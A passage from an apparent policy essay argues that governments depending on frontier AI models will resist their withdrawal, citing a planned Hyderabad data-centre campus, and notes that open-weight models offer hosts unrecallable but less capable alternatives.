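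Governments will also resist withdrawals more as they come to depend on the models. A subsidiary of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services plans a campus of up to 1,000 MW in Hyderabad for frontier AI companies and other large customers. The state's chief minister, A Revanth Reddy, says access to AI models and computing is "fast-becoming public infrastructure" (The Pioneer, *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad*, 2026). A minister who sees models this way will not readily accept that a company in San Francisco can withdraw them.

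A host that wants a model nobody can withdraw can use one with open weights. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) says the company is including its open-weight models in OpenAI for Countries. The host would usually have to accept a less capable model, and the lab could not recall it if it turned out to be dangerous.
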